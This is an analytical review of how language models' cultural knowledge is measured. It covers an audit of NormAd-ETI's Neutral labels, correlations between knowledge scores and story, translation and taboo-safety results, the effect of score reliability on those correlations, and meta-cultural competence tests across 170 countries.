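In one story from NormAd-ETI, a benchmark about everyday etiquette, someone greets a host and thanks her before leaving. The model has to judge whether this is acceptable in Peru. The official answer is "neither", for a reason that does not appear in the question, although "yes" seems reasonable.

Comparing what models know with how they respond requires a knowledge score with construct validity. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited NormAd-ETI in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* and found that its single score combines two different judgements. Even if a score is valid, models that know more may not give better responses. Published figures suggest that greater knowledge goes with better responses in stories about India, but there is little sign of this for taboos.

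### Labels that depend on a hidden rule

NormAd-ETI contains 2,615 short stories from 75 countries. For each one, a model classifies someone's behaviour as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, which the benchmark calls Neutral. The correct answer is acceptable for 943 stories, unacceptable for 875 and Neutral for 797.

Every story comes in three versions. One gives a specific rule of etiquette, another gives the country and an abstract value, and the last gives only the country. The less the prompt contains, the more the model has to rely on stored knowledge.

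For the Neutral stories, the benchmark's designers paired each story with a rule from a different group of cultures. The rule paired with the polite guest is about dressing neatly and avoiding old clothes, which has nothing to do with thanking a host, so the answer is "neither", meaning that the rule does not apply. That answer makes sense when the prompt includes the rule, but when the prompt names only Peru, the model has no rule to judge. Knowing the country doesn't help either, because the designers wrote the story for Austria and attached Peru to it later.

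A single answer therefore covers both applicability (whether the norm has any bearing on the behaviour) and conformity (whether the behaviour follows the norm). The original prompt does not define "neither", so a model could also use it for borderline behaviour.

Singh and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and two commercial models they call "frontier", GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Average accuracy was 78% when the models were given the rule, 61% when they were given the country and value, and 55% when they were given only the country. This drop may not reflect a lack of cultural knowledge.

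In the published results for each label, Neutral stories account for about 13 of the 24 points lost between the first version and the last. Their answers depend on a rule missing from the prompt, so just over half of the fall has a cause other than missing knowledge. The other 11 points, 9 from violations that models accepted and 2 from acceptable behaviour that they rejected, may well reflect missing knowledge. For example, when the prompt named only the country, one model accepted all 22 of the stories' mistakes about gifts in Latin America, and another accepted only one.

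The last column below leaves out the Neutral stories. It is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Rule given | Country only | Country only, without Neutral stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 65% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 71% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 56% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 75% | 56% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 80% | 50% | 69% |
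| Ministral 3B | 66% | 44% | 57% |

Gemini's score of 65% is a badly misleading measure of its knowledge, because the model answered 94% of the other stories correctly but none of the Neutral ones. A model with perfect knowledge of etiquette that never answered "neither" would score only 70%. The ranking is more robust than the scores, since leaving out the Neutral stories raises the scores by 14 to 29 points but does not change the order of the models, even though four of them were almost tied originally.

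### Asking about relevance and acceptability separately

Singh and colleagues also split the original question in two. One new question asked only whether the norm applied. The other asked for a yes-or-no judgement of the behaviour, and used only the 1,818 stories with a relevant rule. They scored both with Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

The applicability score is the share of Neutral stories that the model calls irrelevant to the norm, minus the share of other stories that it calls irrelevant. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that can't tell the two kinds apart scores 0.

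The results for Qwen3.5 9B show why the split matters. With the rule in the prompt, the model classified the norm as not applicable to about 85% of the Neutral stories and 10% of the others, a J of about 0.75. On the original question, it answered "neither" for only 9% of the Neutral stories. The original score gave almost no sign that the model could usually recognise an irrelevant rule.

| Average J of seven models | Rule given | Country and value | Country only |
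|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Conformity | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise how far applicability falls when the prompt gives only the country. This drop reflects the test more than the models, since a model that isn't given the rule has little information to work from. The two commercial models still did slightly better than chance (0.11 and 0.15), perhaps because a story written for Austria does not always fit Peru.

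An obvious fix is to keep the single question and define "neither" in the prompt. This raised accuracy on Neutral stories by 33 percentage points but lowered it on the other stories by 13. Because there are more than twice as many of the other stories, overall accuracy rose by only about one point. More than half of the improvement on Neutral stories also appeared when the prompt said vaguely that "neither" was allowed, without defining it, so some models apparently improved just because the prompt encouraged that answer.

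A version with four options that each mentioned relevance did no better. With only the country in the prompt, models got 69% of the Neutral stories right but also answered Neutral for 59% of the others.

Even when asked separately, a model can confuse whether a rule is relevant with whether behaviour is acceptable. Suppose the rule is that guests take off their shoes, and a guest in the story keeps them on. The rule applies, since the guest breaks it, but a model may answer "does not apply" because the behaviour is wrong. Singh and colleagues measured this confusion by comparing how often a model called the rule irrelevant for violations and for acceptable behaviour, two rates that should be equal.

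With the rule in the prompt, the two figures were within a point of each other for both commercial models. The gap was 55 points for Mistral 7B, 56 for Gemma and 60 for Ministral. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models may not represent the two ideas separately. But the gap was only 6 points for Qwen3.5 9B and 11 for Qwen3.5 4B, a smaller model than Mistral 7B, so size alone does not explain the confusion. Having Gemma write a short rationale first cut its gap from 56 points to 15. The software that ran Gemma differed slightly between the two tests, but a change this large suggests that Gemma could distinguish the two ideas better than its immediate answers indicated.

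Singh and colleagues recommend that a successor to NormAd-ETI label each story for applicability, define every answer option, and report conformity only for stories where a norm applies. It would publish the two results separately, along with the measure of confusion. These changes are sensible, but they would not fix the problem with the Neutral stories in the country-only version. The prompt would have to state a rule for those stories, or the benchmark would have to drop them. The audit also did not collect new human judgements, so it is unknown how well people would do if given only the country.

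### Ranking models and measuring gaps

Leaving out the Neutral stories changed the models' knowledge scores but not their ranking. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between models, provided that models with higher knowledge scores also give better responses. Even then, the highest-ranked model can fail to use many of the facts it knows, because the knowledge-application gap concerns individual facts within one model rather than differences between models.

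| Model | Facts known | Known facts applied in a task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| C | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| D | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

The correlation between knowledge and application is 1, so the best model always scores highest on the quiz. But every model fails to apply 40% of the facts in the test.

The correlation can also be weak when models apply nearly all the facts they know. For example, if three models know 80%, 81% and 82% of the facts and apply 79%, 80% and 79%, the gaps are only 1 to 3 points, but the correlation is zero because the models are so similar. The strength of the correlation is therefore not evidence of whether models use what they know.

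### Knowledge and errors in Indian stories

Two of the studies that tested for a gap also published enough data to compare models. The correlations below are calculated from their tables and do not appear in the papers.

Bhagat and colleagues gave six models a quiz made from errors in stories set in India. This table ranks the models by their English quiz scores and by how few errors annotators found in their stories.

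| Model | Quiz accuracy | Rank | Errors per story | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 1 | 3.9 | 2 | −1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 3 | 5.8 | 4 | −1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 4 | 6.5 | 5 | −1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 5 | 5.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 6 | 7.8 | 6 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation uses the squares of the differences $d$ and the number of models $n$:

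$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.77$$

The models that did better on the quiz also tended to make fewer errors in their stories. The correlation is 0.89 for the Indic-language quiz scores.

However, with only six models, the two rankings would agree at least this well for the English scores about 5% of the time even if they were unrelated. The English correlation also falls to 0.60 when the models are ranked by the share of culture-specific items they misrepresented, a measure that gives Llama no credit for its short stories.

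Stories with fewer errors also aren't always better. Across individual stories, Bhagat and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.27 between the number of errors and readers' ratings of how relatable the story was. When results are averaged for each of the six models, the rank correlation between English quiz scores and relatability is about 0.75, so the quiz predicts readers' ratings about as well as it predicts the number of errors.

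Some of this agreement could have arisen because the questions came from the same stories. A model with many errors contributed many questions, and if it did especially badly on those, the same errors that raised its error count would also lower its quiz score. This probably had little effect, because the models' average accuracy on questions from their own errors was almost the same as on the full quiz.

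General ability is a more likely explanation, since stronger models tend to do better at most things, including quizzes and stories. The correlation is even stronger across the seven models in Yuan and colleagues' translation study. The share of sentences whose culture-specific items a model knew has a rank correlation of about 0.96 with the accuracy of its translations. Larger models in the same family did better on both measures, so a quiz on an unrelated subject such as chemistry might have predicted translation accuracy nearly as well.

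### Knowledge and unsafe responses to taboos

*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* gives scores for 12 models on its CulShield benchmark. If knowledge made responses safer, models with higher accuracy on the yes-or-no questions would give fewer unsafe responses to the trap questions.

| Language | All 12 models | Without PolyLM 13B |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.43 | −0.01 |
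| Chinese | −0.57 | −0.36 |
| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.09 |

The English correlation depends entirely on PolyLM 13B, which had the lowest accuracy (45%) and the most violations (92%). There is no reason to discard PolyLM's results, but a correlation that disappears when one model is removed is little help in choosing among the others. The Chinese correlation is still in the expected direction without PolyLM, but with only 11 models, a correlation of −0.36 could easily arise by chance.

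The 12 models are not independent either. Five are versions of Qwen3, and some of these are the same model with and without reasoning. In English, reasoning raised the accuracy and lowered the violation rate of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so counting both versions of each contributes to the correlation.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance depended heavily on the task. In the Indian study, it had the best quiz score and the most relatable stories. In CulShield's English tests, it ranked in the middle for knowledge but had the second-highest violation rate, 87%. It was also the least likely to reject harmless behaviour on the yes-or-no questions, so it may object less in general, which would increase its violation rate on the traps.

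The weak correlation also fits the comparison of individual taboos, where recognising a taboo made hardly any difference to whether a model responded safely. But CulShield's strict rule for counting violations affects both comparisons, so they are not independent evidence.

### How unreliable scores weaken a correlation

A weak correlation can also come from noisy tests. A measured score consists of a true score and some random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects true differences, and it equals the correlation we would expect between two independent runs of the same test. Random errors do not make two sets of scores rise and fall together, but they do spread each set out, so the correlation shrinks:

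$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation between knowledge and responses is 0.8. The quiz has a reliability of 0.9, but the response scores have a reliability of only 0.4 because the judge is inconsistent. The square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, so researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. They might conclude that knowledge matters only moderately, when the judge's inconsistency causes most of the drop from 0.8.

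For individual responses, unreliable scores could realistically make the correlation between knowledge and response quality look weaker than it is. In the translation study, the judge scored the same translations twice, and its two sets of accuracy scores correlated at only 0.64. If we take 0.64 as the judge's reliability and assume a short quiz has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.28.

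Averages over many responses are much more reliable, because random errors tend to cancel out. CulShield has 2,021 taboos, so chance in the choice of taboos would shift a model's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The accuracy scores of the 11 models other than PolyLM have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. The reliability of their scores is therefore roughly

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{6.4}\right)^2 \approx 0.98$$

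The same calculation gives a similar figure for the violation rates, so random error in the scores would shrink the correlation by only about 2%, too little to explain the near-zero result in English. The small number of models adds much more uncertainty. With 11 models and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.6.

The results from the Indian stories are noisier. Each model wrote about 90 stories, with one reader per story. If errors per story had a standard deviation of five, each model's average would be uncertain by about half an error. Gemini and Llama differ by only 0.4 errors per story, and Gemma and GPT-4.1 by 0.6. If another set of stories reversed the order of both pairs, the rank correlation with English quiz scores would rise from 0.77 to 0.94, though other changes in the ranking could just as easily lower it.

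Correcting for unreliability also makes little difference when a correlation is close to zero. In *AdaCultureSafe*, the correlations between knowledge and respect across customs ranged from −0.05 to 0.03. Even if both scores had a reliability of only 0.25, the correction would raise the highest correlation to just 0.12.

The formula applies only to random errors that are independent between the two tests. If the same judge scored both and favoured one model's style, the shared error could increase the correlation. The country-only version of NormAd-ETI would mark the same sensible answers to Neutral stories wrong every time, so its scores could be highly reliable without being valid.

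### Patterns of similarity among 170 countries

Separate facts may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers should measure AI systems' ability to deal with cultural variation as well as their knowledge of particular cultures. For instance, a model that has learned that breakfasts differ between countries could ask what someone usually eats, even if it has learned nothing about that person's cuisine.

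*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns part of this idea into a test. The test covers 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency. For each domain, the researchers ask a model the same question about every country and record the probability it assigns to each answer on a long list. They then calculate how similar the answers are for each pair of countries. According to the abstract, the resulting measure is better than existing ones at predicting how well a model serves users from unfamiliar cultures.

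The method draws on Cultural Consensus Theory, which anthropologists use when a question has no answer key. As *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains, the first step is to measure how strongly each pair of respondents' answers correlate. Each respondent gets a competence score from the main pattern in these correlations, with higher scores for people whose answers follow the consensus. The consensus answer is an average weighted toward the more competent respondents. In the 170-country study, countries in effect take the place of respondents.

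Two numbers summarise each table of similarities. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. In their usual forms, both depend on the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, which give the strength of each independent pattern, from strongest to weakest:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \text{gap ratio} = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

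Here $p_i$ is an eigenvalue's share of the total. An example with three countries, where each pair has a similarity of either 1 or 0, is enough to show how the numbers vary.

| Answers | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries the same | 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two the same, one different | 2, 1, 0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| All three different | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |

In this small example, one number falls as the other rises. With 170 countries, both can be high if most countries share some answers and each also has some of its own. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account of the study, gives an example of each combination.

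| Domain | Distinct patterns | Agreement | Expected structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High | Much the same everywhere |
| Currency | Many | Low | Each country has its own |
| Food | Many | High | Shared staples with local variations |
| Religion | Few | Low | A few large blocs |

For comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. The eight models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, included GPT-2 and versions of Llama, Gemma and Aya. Llama 8B matched the human ranking best, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter version. Gemma 2B and 9B scored about the same. GPT-2, by far the oldest, treated all countries alike in every domain.

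The researchers infer that larger instruction-tuned models gain little on this measure. That may be true of these models, but chance can easily affect a ranking of only nine domains, and the study tested no large commercial models. The human ranking also reflects people's expectations, which may differ from how much countries actually vary.

All eight models placed food near currency, at the country-specific end. The researchers take this as evidence that models learn national foods as separate stereotypes. But the people in the survey also placed national dishes near currency, so the models' answer on food is close to the human one. The question may also hide similarities between cuisines. If the possible answers are names of dishes, two countries whose national dishes share most of their ingredients will look completely different whenever the names differ.

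The researchers tested whether the similarity measure predicts useful responses by having six models recommend recipes in 1,200 conversations. GPT-4o played users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. An automated judge scored how well the recipe suited the user and how hard the model tried to understand that user. The Llama models, which had done well on the similarity measure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, despite their strong results on older tests of factual knowledge. Aya 8B improved only when the prompt encouraged it to ask about the user's background.

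This is an extrinsic test, and the result favours the new measure over fact quizzes. The 1,200 conversations make each model's average more precise, but the prediction is still based on only six models, and models from the same family probably behave similarly. Any measure that puts Llama above Gemma would have predicted much of the result, even if it had nothing to do with culture. Aya's improvement also suggests that the scores depended partly on a tendency to ask questions, which a developer can change with an instruction.

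Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Their rankings were similar to the judge's, which is some evidence that the judge could identify the better models. But the volunteers found the recipes repetitive and shallow, often clichés or small variations on one dish, so even the highest-ranked models were not giving very good advice.
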